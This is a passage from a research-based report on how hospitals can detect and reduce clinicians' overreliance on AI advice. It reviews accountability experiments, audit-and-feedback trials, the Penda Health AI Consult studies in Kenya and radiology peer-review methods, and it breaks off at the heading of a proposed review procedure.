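*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) reports the closest experiment with clinicians, a pilot study. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays on four occasions and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. They had no AI results the first time. On the other occasions they saw results they believed came from an AI, and the researchers had made 12 of these wrong. In one condition the radiologists believed the AI results would be deleted, and in others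 they believed the results would be saved.

Bernstein and colleagues found that wrong AI results led radiologists to make errors they had not made without AI, and that the effect was weaker when they thought the AI result would be deleted. Saving the AI's result thus seems to have made them more likely to follow it. One explanation is that a radiologist who overrules a saved result leaves a record of the disagreement, and they imagined that a later reader would side with the AI and use that record as evidence of a mistake.

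The study included only six radiologists, too few to settle the matter. It did not test review by a colleague, and nobody told the radiologists that they would have to explain their reasoning. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a log is harmless until someone reads it.

No published experiment appears to have made clinicians answer to a reviewer for AI-assisted decisions and then measured their accuracy. In the closest success in medicine, which did not involve AI, doctors who had to write a justification for certain antibiotic prescriptions wrote fewer inappropriate ones. A trial for clinical AI could randomly assign doctors to no review, review of outcomes or review of process, with seeded errors in all three groups. It would have to report the overreliance rate and the uptake rate.

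The simulator results are most likely to carry over where contrary evidence is easy to find, as with a blood test one click away. They carry over less well to image reading, where the doctor has already seen the evidence and has to interpret it. Omission errors are another problem. If reviewers read only cases with an AI alert, they will never ask about those without one, and doctors would soon learn which decisions attract questions.

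An ongoing trial may separate the effects of different parts of accountability that hospitals tend to introduce together. Dharanikota and Ilango (2026), in *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, registered two experiments, each with about 400 online participants who forecast demand for products with an AI's help. The first varies whether the participant or a separate analytics team is responsible for the AI's errors. The second separates liability (who takes the blame), auditability (whether anyone monitors performance) and contestability (whether users can challenge the AI's output). The researchers will measure how far participants move towards the AI's forecast and how accurate their final forecasts are. The trial runs until December 2027. If monitoring alone changes how people use the advice, that would support using logs even without a threat of blame, though the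 effect would still need testing on clinicians, who have more at stake than participants earning a forecasting bonus.

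## Feeding audit results back to clinicians

Audit and feedback means measuring clinicians' practice and showing them the results, often alongside a target or their colleagues' results. Researchers have tested it in almost 300 randomised trials, mostly on prescribing and test ordering rather than the use of AI. A network of clinics in Kenya has since tried it with clinical AI, but its aim was to get clinicians to follow the software's advice more often.

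### How the loop works

A hospital chooses a measure, collects the data, compares the clinician's results with a target or with colleagues' results, and shows the comparison to the clinician. The hospital and the clinician then agree on an action, and the hospital measures again.

Suppose an emergency department wants fewer cases like the earlier one, in which a doctor accepted an AI diagnosis of pneumonia without opening the blood test that pointed to heart failure. It uses the audit log to measure how often doctors signed off on AI-assisted cases with an abnormal test result without opening that result. Over six months, one doctor left the result unopened in 30 of 100 cases, while the best tenth of the department averaged 10 in 100. A respected colleague reviews the figures and a few of the cases with the doctor. They find that on night shifts the results often arrive after the doctor has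 asked the AI for a suggestion. They agree that the doctor will check for pending results before asking the AI, and in the next six months the figure falls to 18 in 100.

That fall does not prove that the feedback worked. A doctor singled out after an unusually bad half-year will probably do better in the next one anyway. The laboratory may also have become faster. To rule out such explanations, the department needs to compare the doctors who received feedback with similar doctors who did not.

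### What the trials found

*Audit and feedback* (Ivers, Yogasingam and colleagues, 2025), a Cochrane systematic review, covers 292 randomised trials. Physicians received the feedback in 81% of them. In the 177 trials that allowed a comparison with no feedback, the median improvement was 2.7 percentage points, meaning that clinicians followed the recommended practice about three more times in every hundred. The middle half of the results ranged from 0.0 to 8.6 points, so about a quarter showed no improvement or a decline. A meta-analysis, which gave larger trials more weight, put the average improvement at 6.2 points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2). Ivers and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as moderate. The current version of the review is dated 2026, but its evidence still ends in June 2020, before language models reached clinics.

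Earlier editions reached similar conclusions but found somewhat larger gains. The 2003 edition found a median gain of 7 points in 47 studies, according to *Growing Literature, Stagnant Science?*. *Repeated analyses of national clinical audit reports demonstrate improvements in feedback methods* reports that the 2012 edition found a median gain of 4.3 points in 140 trials, with the middle half of results between 0.5 and 16 points. The gains may have shrunk partly because ordinary care has improved, leaving less to correct.

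How much feedback helps depends heavily on how often clinicians already follow recommended practice. In the meta-analysis, feedback multiplied the odds of recommended practice by 1.47. That would raise the share of abnormal results that doctors open from 50% to about 60%, but from 90% to only about 93%. A hospital should therefore find out how much checking its clinicians already do before it pays for a feedback programme.

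Feedback had larger effects when it covered the individual rather than the team, compared the recipient with top performers or a benchmark, and came with a specific plan for improvement. It also helped to involve a local champion the recipient already knew, to discuss the results rather than just send a report, and to support clinicians in using them. Most of these findings come from comparing different trials with one another, so other differences between the trials may explain them. Such findings can be fragile. The 2012 edition linked repeated feedback to larger effects, but the 2025 edition linked it to smaller ones, perhaps because organisers repeat feedback when a problem is stubborn. Trials that directly compared two kinds of feedback support comparing clinicians with their peers and designing reports so that clinicians can identify the most important problems and act on them.

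Most doctors have too few informative cases for the department to calculate a meaningful individual rate of overreliance. Checking is easier to measure because the AI doesn't have to be wrong for a case to count. With 200 relevant cases, the department could estimate, to within about six percentage points, how often a doctor leaves abnormal results unopened. It could report the overreliance rate for the whole department and give individual doctors their own checking figures, along with any cases in which they abandoned a right answer.

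A hospital should choose its top performers from doctors who reject the AI's wrong advice and also accept its correct advice, because the doctor with the lowest overreliance rate may simply ignore the AI. In prescribing, by contrast, the doctor with the fewest inappropriate prescriptions is usually a good example to follow.

These results may not carry over to AI at all. A doctor who prescribes an unnecessary antibiotic often knows the guideline and departs from it out of habit or to satisfy the patient. Feedback can change that choice, and it can probably also persuade a doctor to open a blood test result before accepting a diagnosis. But a doctor who reads the result and still defers to a wrong AI diagnosis has misjudged which source to believe. Seeing a monthly percentage will not teach that doctor to recognise wrong answers, which would require going through actual cases.

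### Antibiotics that needed a written reason

Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016) ran the best-known trial of asking doctors for their reasons, though it did not involve AI. *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* covers 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles, and visits by adults with illnesses that antibiotics do not help, such as influenza and acute bronchitis. All the clinicians received education about prescribing guidelines. The researchers then randomly assigned the practices to receive none, some or all of three interventions for 18 months.

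The first, suggested alternatives, used the electronic health record to propose treatments other than antibiotics. The second, accountable justification, prompted clinicians who ordered an antibiotic to type a reason, which colleagues could see in the patient's record. If they typed nothing, a note that they had given no justification appeared there instead. They could avoid the note by cancelling the order. The third, peer comparison, was a monthly email comparing each clinician's rate of inappropriate prescribing with the rates of the best performers. Only peer comparison is audit and feedback in the usual sense.

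In *Effects of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care*, Linder, Meeker and colleagues (2017) followed the clinicians for another 12 months after the interventions stopped. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* gives the results of that follow-up, which covered 7,489 visits.

| Share of visits with an inappropriate antibiotic | Start of trial | After 18 months | Start of follow-up | 12 months later |
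|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 24.1% | 13.1% | 14.2% | 11.8% |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 7.4% | 8.8% |
| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | 4.8% | 6.3% |

The two middle columns describe roughly the same moment. They differ slightly, probably because the follow-up used its own statistical model.

Inappropriate prescribing fell by 11 points even in the control group, so the interventions account for less than half of the fall in each of the other groups. Accountable justification reduced it by 7.0 points more than in the control group, and peer comparison by 5.2 points more. Suggested alternatives had an estimated effect of 5.0 points, but the confidence interval just included zero. That estimate is close to the one for peer comparison, so the trial gives little reason to think one worked better than the other over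 the 18 months.

A smaller pilot of the same interventions, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, shows how simple before-and-after comparisons can mislead. Prescribing for illnesses that do not need antibiotics fell from 24.7% of visits to 5.2%, but none of the interventions was significantly associated with the fall. Without a control group, a clinic that had introduced one of them would probably have credited it with the improvement.

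A year after the interventions ended, only the peer comparison group still prescribed significantly fewer inappropriate antibiotics than the control group. Linder and colleagues suggest that clinicians quickly notice when an on-screen prompt disappears, whereas the peer comparison emails may have made careful prescribing part of how they saw themselves as professionals. The effects of peer comparison do not always last so well. *Antibiotic Prescribing Patterns for Respiratory Tract Illnesses* reports that in 29 other practices, education and peer feedback coincided with a fall in prescribing from 35.2% to 23.0% of visits for respiratory illness. In the 14 months after the feedback stopped, the rate rose to 28.9%, reversing about half of the fall.

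### From antibiotics to AI advice

Accountable justification is the tested intervention most similar to logging a doctor's reasons for accepting AI advice, because it prompts clinicians for their reasoning as they decide and keeps the answer where a colleague may read it. In the pneumonia case, the software could have prompted the doctor at 14:11 to record which findings had led them to drop the diagnosis of heart failure. The true answer was that the AI had suggested pneumonia, which few doctors would want to leave in a patient's record. The doctor could easily have looked for a better reason by opening the blood test.

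In the antibiotic trial, however, guidelines for influenza had already settled which choice doctors needed to justify. When an AI suggests a diagnosis, either accepting or rejecting it may be the mistake, so asking doctors to justify only one would push them towards the other. A hospital could instead ask for a reason whenever the doctor's initial judgement differs from the AI output, whichever the doctor finally chooses. This would still mean a lot of typing, since the two differ in a quarter of all cases in the earlier worked example.

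Doctors may also learn to answer the prompt without thinking, using a stock phrase such as "consistent with clinical picture" that fits almost any diagnosis. Language models make this easier because the doctor can paste the AI's own explanation into the box. A prompt that asks for one finding against the chosen diagnosis would be harder to answer this way, though nobody appears to have tested one on clinicians who use AI.

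In the follow-up, the benefit of accountable justification largely disappeared without the prompt, which suggests keeping such a prompt on. The follow-up does not show whether clinicians would still think about the prompt after five years.

### Feedback on AI alerts in Kenya

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, has included most of the recommended features in its feedback to clinicians who use AI. Its clinicians are mainly clinical officers, who complete three years of training and a one-year internship. In 2024 Penda gave them a language model that commented on a visit when the clinician clicked a button. They used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

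In January 2025 Penda introduced AI Consult, which runs in the background and checks each entry when a clinician finishes a field in the record, such as the diagnosis or the medication. It used GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed. A green mark means the software found no problems, and a yellow bell offers advice that the clinician can ignore. A red alert opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before changing the decision or keeping it. Because clinicians enter their own answer before the AI responds, the log contains their initial judgement as well as the AI's response and the final decision.

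*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 57 clinicians who had AI Consult with 49 who did not, over 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. For the second group, the software ran in shadow mode, logging alerts without displaying them. This let Penda compare how often clinicians resolved a problem with and without seeing an alert.

Penda's main measure was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last AI response in any category was red. In the first weeks it was between 35% and 40% in both groups, so the alerts were making little difference. Penda reviewed the alerts, found them generally sound and began a campaign to get clinicians to act on them. Managers told clinicians their own left in red rates and which tenth of their peers they fell into. Many were surprised by where they stood. A respected clinician at each clinic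 acted as a champion and coached colleagues. Penda also publicised cases in which acting on an alert had improved a patient's care. Coaches helped with practical obstacles too, such as clinicians writing up visits so late that the patient might already have collected the medicine. They taught these clinicians to document as they went.

The "left in red" rate then fell to 20% among clinicians with AI Consult and stayed at 40% among those without it. Independent physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, also rated a random sample of 5,666 visits for errors. The table shows how much lower the error rates were with AI Consult than without it, before and during the campaign.

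| Type of error | Relative reduction before the campaign (95% CI) | Relative reduction during the campaign (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

Korom and colleagues take the larger reductions as evidence for the campaign. This is plausible, but Penda improved the software at the same time. In the first weeks, responses were often slow and red alerts did not reliably appear, so clinicians may have begun to act on the alerts partly because they saw them more often. Penda gave no group the improved software without the coaching and peer comparison, so nobody can say how much the feedback contributed. The confidence intervals for the two periods also overlap, and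 the reduction for tests became slightly smaller.

The feedback did not work for everyone. The left in red rate fell from 20% to zero among the clinicians who responded best to alerts, but rose towards the end of the campaign among those with the highest rates. Korom and colleagues suspect that the latter had generally disengaged. In the Cochrane review, effects tended to be larger where there was more room for improvement, and these clinicians had the most, but a poor ranking may discourage someone who has already stopped paying attention. A hospital would need to find out why such a clinician ignores the alerts before sending another ranking.

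Clinicians also seem to have learned from the tool. The share of visits in which the first AI response in any category was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, and stayed between 45% and 50% among those without it. Since a clinician's first entry comes before the AI's comment on it, this is some evidence against loss of skill. But clinicians may partly have learned to write notes that avoid red responses. Their notes grew from about 500 characters to 600, although notes in the other group also grew, from 400 to 490. Penda did not test whether the improvement would last without the tool.

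The improvement came with longer visits, which typically lasted 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without it. Patients reported similar outcomes. After eight days, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool were not feeling better, against 4.3% of the others, a difference that chance could explain. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

The log needs to record whether a clinician saw an alert, because feedback would help only if the clinician saw it and ignored it. Early in the rollout, an infant who later died came in with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. AI Consult issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Penda had not yet begun to record acknowledgements, so its reviewers could not tell whether the clinician had ignored the alerts or never seen them.

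### What the left in red rate rewards

Penda wanted to correct underreliance, because its clinicians were not using good advice. Its feedback rewarded them for making red alerts go away. The same method could worsen overreliance in a hospital whose doctors already accept too much of the AI's advice.

Independent physicians found a treatment error in 68.1% of the visits that ended with a red alert for treatment. They found no clinically meaningful error in the other 31.9%, so a clinician who changed the treatment in those visits just to clear the alert would have been changing an acceptable decision. For tests, red alerts had no detectable relation to errors. Physicians found errors in 29.4% of visits left in red and 30.7% of those left in green. One clinician complained that the software objected to injections even when the notes said that the patient could not keep any medicine down. Prescribing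 tablets would be the easiest way to improve that clinician's left in red rate, but the patient would vomit them up.

The measure also excludes visits that end in green. Physicians found treatment errors in 33.6% of those visits, and a clinician who took the green mark as clearance might never look for them. A clinician could make many of these potential omission errors and still rank among the best at Penda. Two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error, so these percentages are inexact, but they are too large for disagreement alone to explain.

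To reduce overreliance, a hospital would have to base its feedback on different cases. It could take a random sample that includes green marks and overridden alerts, have a panel establish the correct decisions, and show each clinician the wrong advice they followed and the correct advice they rejected. The panel would make this much more expensive than Penda's measure, which the software calculates automatically. A cheaper option is to give clinicians feedback on whether they opened the relevant evidence, which rewards neither agreement nor disagreement with the AI.

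### The randomised trial that followed

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested AI Consult in more of Penda's clinics, with patients' health as the main outcome. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, they found that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Any benefit to patients over two weeks is therefore probably modest.

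Experts who reviewed the records of 2,000 visits were more likely to find an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan when the clinician had used the tool. This doesn't prove that patients received better care, because a tool that comments on documentation may improve clinicians' notes more than their care.

Agweyu and colleagues also had experts examine 1,000 red alerts and the clinicians' responses to them.

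| Experts' finding | Share of 1,000 red alerts |
|---|---|
| Advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 91.8% |
| Advice neutral | 4.0% |
| Advice unsafe or inappropriate to some degree | 4.2% |
| Clinician followed the advice fully | 19.5% |
| Clinician followed it partly | 57.3% |
| Clinician did not follow it | 23.2% |
| Clinician's response not justified | 71.6% |

Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, and the experts considered 716 responses unjustified. So in at least 521 of the unjustified responses, clinicians followed the advice only partly or not at all. Since most of the advice was good, the main problem was probably still underreliance, even in a network that had worked hard to reduce it.

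The figures provide little evidence about overreliance. Only 42 alerts contained advice that was unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, too few to estimate an overreliance rate precisely, and reviewing only red alerts leaves out omission errors. One secondary result suggests that omission errors are worth examining. Clinicians with the tool identified 50% of the relevant patients as being at risk of type 2 diabetes, compared with 54% for those without it. Clinicians with the tool may have looked less carefully for problems that the AI did not raise. But the researchers compared many outcomes, and one difference of this size could easily arise by chance.

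The trial tested the tool but not the feedback, because no group had the tool without Penda's earlier efforts to promote it. The trial also began four days after the earlier rollout ended, so some clinicians in the control group had probably used AI Consult before and kept what they had learned, which would make the two groups more alike.

### Why outcomes alone may not be enough

If an AI is wrong often enough, clinicians might notice from treating their own patients, and hospitals would not need to give them feedback. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this with physicians who treated fictitious patients online.

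In the first experiment, 105 physicians each saw 60 patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half of them highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half less sensitive. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug and learned immediately whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless, because 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. After the last patient, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group on a scale from 0 to 100. The correct answer for both was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates.

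An average physician would be expected to give the drug to 89.3% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 55.7% of the others, and to rate its effectiveness at 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second. These results show that the physicians' own treatment decisions had helped to make the labels look right.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 30 | 30 |
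| Patients who receive the drug | 27 | 17 |
| Patients who recover, with or without the drug | 19 | 14 |
| Recovery rate among those who receive the drug | 70% | 70% |

A physician who remembers only how many patients recovered will conclude that the AI was right, because five more recovered in the group the AI favoured. To find the mistake, the physician has to compare only the patients who received the drug.

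In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug. The physicians still gave it to 78.3% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 36.8% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the correct rating for both was zero. This time the groups had the same overall recovery rate, so uneven treatment cannot be the whole explanation. Because the physicians treated most of the patients labelled highly sensitive, they saw many recoveries after treatment in that group and few without it.

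The experiments leave out most of what doctors normally know about a patient, and Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to a classification may be reasonable when the disease is unfamiliar. They did not test the same labels from a human expert, so the effect may not be specific to AI. The physicians were also recruited through an online platform and reported their own profession. Still, the physicians misjudged the drug despite receiving immediate and complete information about recoveries, which is more than most doctors get.

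Immediate feedback, combined with payment, worked much better in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment. But a patient's recovery is far less informative than a marked answer to a puzzle, because patients sometimes recover after the wrong treatment or fail to recover after the right one. An audit can combine many cases and make the comparison for the doctor, for example by reporting that the drug worked equally well in both groups. Nobody has tested whether physicians would believe such a report over the AI's label.

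An audit can make that comparison only if some doctors don't follow the AI's advice. The doctors in the first experiment gave the drug to more than half of the patients whom the AI had labelled less sensitive, and those patients' recoveries were the evidence against the label. If every doctor in a hospital withheld the drug from such patients, the hospital would have no record of how they respond to it and could not discover the error from its own outcomes.

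## Peer review of AI-assisted cases

If every doctor in a hospital follows a wrong AI label, the error may never show up in the hospital's outcomes. A colleague who examines the evidence without seeing the label can still catch it. Peer review is older than clinical AI and is most systematic in radiology, where the images stay on file and reviewers can reread them. Most of the evidence on how well peer review works therefore comes from radiologists working without AI.

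| Form of review | Source of cases | What the reviewer sees | Record | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored re-reading | Earlier scans that come up for comparison, or a random selection | The images and the colleague's report, often with a newer scan | A score | The department looks into poor scores |
| Peer learning | Mostly cases that colleagues submit | The images, the report and often the outcome | A lesson, without a score | Feedback to the reader and a group discussion |
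| Double reading | Every case of a certain type | The same images, with or without the first reading | A second reading | The readers settle disagreements, usually in time to change treatment |
| Morbidity and mortality conference | Deaths, complications and missed diagnoses | The whole course of care, including the outcome | Causes and planned changes | The department changes how it works |

### Scoring a colleague's report

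RADPEER, the American College of Radiology's scoring programme, makes peer review part of routine work. Radiologists who compare a new scan with an earlier one also score their colleague's report on the earlier scan. A score of 1 means agreement, 2 means an understandable miss, and 3 means a mistake that radiologists should avoid most of the time. The reviewer adds "b" to a 2 or 3 if the mistake is likely to matter clinically and "a" if it isn't. ACR's *Radpeer Data Dictionary* also lists three reasons for a discrepancy: perception, interpretation and communication. Some departments choose cases at random instead. Radiology Today describes a Massachusetts hospital where colleagues scored two random cases a day for each radiologist.

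*A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program*, a pilot study, found discrepancies in 0.7% of cases and cites earlier studies of RADPEER that found them in 2.9% to 4.4%. Such rates depend heavily on how willing reviewers are to report errors. *Integration of Peer Review in PACS Results in a Marked Increase* (2019) describes a department that built scoring into its image viewer. Among radiologists who adopted the new tool, the average rate of reported significant discrepancies rose from 0.19% to 0.93%. Reviewers had probably been leaving most errors unreported, since radiologists' accuracy is unlikely to have fallen that much.

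The rate can be far higher when reviewers do not know whose work they are judging. In *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, three chest specialists rated a shuffled mix of reports by radiologists and AI models. Of their ratings of the radiologists' reports, 30.3% were 2b or 3b. Specialists in a research study may be stricter than colleagues doing routine review, and the study's emergency chest X-rays may be harder than average, but reluctance to mark down colleagues probably explains part of the gap. Jennifer Broder, a radiologist quoted in RSNA's *Peer Learning vs. Peer Review* (2018), said that people "go through the motions of scoring" and may skip cases with significant errors.

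Reviewers also disagree about what counts as an error. In *Interrater agreement in the evaluation of discrepant imaging findings* (2012), 21 radiologists scored the same 25 cases from a hospital's file of discrepancies. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.11, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In 20 of the 25 cases they disagreed about whether there was a discrepancy, even though the researchers had told them what the supposed discrepancy was. A single reviewer's score is therefore weak evidence that a clinician made an error.

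*Transitioning From Peer Review to Peer Learning* (Larson, Broder and colleagues, 2020) concludes that, after nearly 20 years of use, peer review scoring has not been shown to meaningfully affect radiologists' performance or measure it validly. Scoring also rarely identifies poor performers, according to *Optimizing Professional Practice Evaluation to Enable a Nonpunitive Learning Health System Approach*.

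### Reviewing cases without scores

In peer learning, radiologists submit cases that others could learn from, including good catches, and the department discusses them. *Peer Learning and Operationalizing During COVID-19 Pandemic and Beyond* describes a department whose dictation software prompts radiologists to submit cases, which a committee reviews every month. In the United Kingdom, 97% of hospitals hold meetings at which radiologists discuss anonymised cases, according to RSNA's *Peer Learning Across the Globe*. Health Imaging describes a related method in which a group reviews random cases and asks only whether the report should change.

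Sharpe, Huffman and colleagues (2018), in *Implementation of a Peer Learning Program Replacing Score-Based Peer Review*, compared a department before and after it stopped scoring. Each month, submissions rose from 3 discrepancies to 36 learning opportunities, and the number of radiologists taking part rose from 5 to 35. Improvement projects increased from 5 to 61. These figures show that people used the new programme much more, but they don't measure whether radiologists then made fewer errors.

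Trinh, Boland and Khorasani (2019), in *Improving Radiology Peer Learning*, compared peer learning alerts with scored review within one hospital over the same six months. Radiologists corrected or added to 23 of 206 reports (11.2%) after an alert and 13 of 4,861 (0.27%) after a scored review. The 41-fold difference partly reflects how cases were selected, since colleagues sent alerts when they had follow-up information about a particular patient, while scored review covered thousands of reports with nothing unusual about them. The comparison does show that an alert from a colleague who knows what happened next is more likely to lead to a correction than a routine score.

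Peer learning seems the better way to get colleagues to talk about AI errors, but it cannot measure how often those errors occur, because volunteers choose the cases. It may also miss the typical case of overreliance, in which a radiologist accepts a wrong AI output, never learns of the error, and so never submits the case.

### Second readers and case conferences

Double reading can catch an error before it harms the patient. In *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call*, consultants re-read 993 scans that trainees had reported overnight. They disagreed with 14.5% of the reports, and 5.6% had discrepancies serious enough to alter treatment. Two experienced readers would probably disagree less often.

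Second readings can also show whether a few people make most of the errors. Health Imaging reports on a hospital that re-read more than 9,000 outside reports and found 176 significant discrepancies. These were spread over 139 radiologists, so a search for one or two careless readers would have missed most of them. Of the radiologists who answered a survey about the feedback, 85% agreed with the second reading.

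A second reader adds most when the two readings are independent, and AI can weaken that independence. *Automated MRI system for clinically significant prostate cancer detection* describes a hospital that added AI to its double reading of prostate scans and assigned 64% of them to one radiologist instead of two. Disagreements about whether to recall the patient fell from 9.9% to 7.2%. The readers may have become more accurate, or they may only have leaned towards the same AI output.

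At morbidity and mortality conferences, a department reviews a death, a complication or a missed diagnosis. Bao and colleagues point out that participants ask what the clinicians knew at each step and why they did or did not order a test. An audit log of the AI's outputs would help answer both questions. According to an article from the American Academy of Family Physicians, such conferences have too often focused on individuals. The article describes a department that has instead held quarterly conferences since 2019 to look for the root causes of errors. Good measurements of whether these conferences change later practice are hard to find. Because the conferences begin with a bad outcome, they also miss every wrong AI output that a clinician accepted without visible harm.

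### Checking where clinician and AI disagree

Hospitals that review AI-assisted reads mostly compare the AI output with the final report and examine the differences. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, an interview study, found this approach fairly common, though ten participants did no monitoring, mostly because their AI projects were at an early stage. Even a large hospital may monitor the software more closely than it monitors the people using it. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 algorithms through run counts, error tickets and annual reviews. Radiologists accept or reject some outputs, but the monitoring does not include regular re-reading of AI-assisted decisions.

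By far the largest review took place during a trial at five English hospital trusts. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, compared AI outputs with radiology reports for 93,326 chest X-rays and found disagreements in 28,261 (30.3%). Experts reviewed 26,505 of these and recommended some action in 4,994. The abstract gives 6,750, which includes 1,756 disagreements that nobody reviewed. Actionable findings were not necessarily errors by the first reader, who may already have reported them, and Woznitza and colleagues know of only a few definite errors. At three minutes per case, the review would have taken more than 1,300 hours.

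A narrower trigger requires far fewer reviews. In *Cross-Check QA*, Chekmeyan, Baccei and Garwood (2023) reviewed a CT scan only if the AI had flagged a finding, the report had not mentioned it, and the radiologist had never opened the AI output. Of more than 111,000 scans, 46 met these conditions, and the AI was right in 26. This method can catch missed findings, but it cannot detect overreliance because it selects only cases in which the radiologist did not look at the AI output.

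Reviewing disagreements generally has the same blind spot. A clinician who accepts a wrong AI answer agrees with the AI, so the case never enters the sample. The English trial suggests how many cases this could miss. The table shows the 558 patients who were later diagnosed with lung cancer.

| First reader's report | AI output | Patients with lung cancer | Median time from X-ray to diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
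| Abnormal | Abnormal | 450 | 38 days |
| Abnormal | Normal | 22 | 50 days |
| Normal | Abnormal | 53 | 106 days |
| Normal | Normal | 33 | 177 days |

Of the 86 patients with a normal report, 33 also had a normal AI output. A review limited to disagreements would skip these 33, who waited longest for a diagnosis. Some of their cancers may not have been visible on the X-ray. Readers may have missed others through omission errors, since they had the AI output when they wrote their reports. Telling the two apart requires re-reading the X-rays.

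When a tool rarely disagrees with clinicians, a review limited to disagreements leaves even more cases unexamined. In a study reported by the trade magazine RT, AI and radiologists agreed on 97.8% of more than 32,000 scans for blood clots in the lungs. The AI missed 15% of the confirmed clots, which radiologists found on their own. Experts at Northwell Health, a New York hospital group, settle such disagreements through an oversight programme, according to AuntMinnie's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight*. At 97.8% agreement, a review limited to disagreements would cover about 700 of 32,000 scans and leave out the other 31,300, including any with a clot that both the AI and the radiologist missed.

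AI can also help choose cases for review. Health Imaging's *Might AI automation improve peer review?* describes software that compared its reading of CT scans with the radiologists' reports and picked out 136 possible discrepancies. Radiologists confirmed 13 missed lesions, or about one for every ten scans they reviewed, compared with at most one in 66 without the software. A model will not flag a lesion it missed the first time, so a hospital should use a different model to look for errors that its clinical AI may have caused.

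### When the reviewer already knows the answer

Wrong AI suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment, and reviewers are no less susceptible. In *Mobile AI-Assisted Oral Lesion Triage for Community Oral Cancer Screening*, expert reviewers found four high-risk lesions that the AI had missed, so they did more than approve its output. But the paper acknowledges that they knew the AI's answers and may have shared its bias.

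Hiding whether a colleague used AI solves only part of the problem. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, had radiologists rate 800 reports from Northwestern Medicine's hospitals, half of them based on an AI draft. The reviewers did not know who had written a report or whether AI had helped, and they rated both kinds as equally accurate. But they were judging finished reports, so if a radiologist had missed a mistake in the AI draft, the reviewer may have accepted it for the same reason. To avoid this, the reviewer has to read the images before seeing any report.

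Reviewers may also defer to the colleague who wrote the report. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* found at least one disagreement between AI and report in 546 of 650 examinations, and the specialist who reviewed them sided with the report in all but two. The AI may have been wrong almost every time. However, it did better in *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection*, where disputes were settled by an independent test. CT confirmed a rib fracture in seven of 11 cases where the AI had flagged one that the report did not mention. The researchers picked these cases as illustrations, so seven in 11 is not a general rate, but the cases show why a better test, where one exists, should override a reviewer's opinion.

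Hindsight is a separate problem, because a shadow that looked like nothing on an earlier scan is obvious to a reviewer who knows that a tumour later grew there. This can easily happen in RADPEER, where the reviewer often has the newer scan open while deciding whether the earlier miss was understandable. *Prevalence, features, and explanations of missed and misinterpreted pancreatic cancer on imaging* addressed this by mixing scans from patients who later developed cancer with scans from patients who did not. The reviewers first read the scans without knowing which were which. After that, one reviewer was told where each tumour had appeared, saw the original report and gave a RADPEER score.

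Whether reviewers judge a case before or after seeing someone else's answer matters, because that answer can change their minds. In *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), a clinician judged whether patients were eligible for clinical trials before seeing a reference panel's verdicts. The clinician disagreed with the panel on 15 of 32 cases. After reading the panel's reasoning, the clinician kept the original verdict in only one of the 15 and revised it or called the case ambiguous in the rest. The panel's reasons may have been good, but a study of one clinician can't show whether the clinician was persuaded or simply deferred. If the clinician had seen the panel's verdicts first, most of these disagreements might never have appeared.

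### A procedure for AI-assisted cases

A five-step review can reduce these problems. Parts of the procedure come from the studies above, but no hospital appears to have published results from using all of it.

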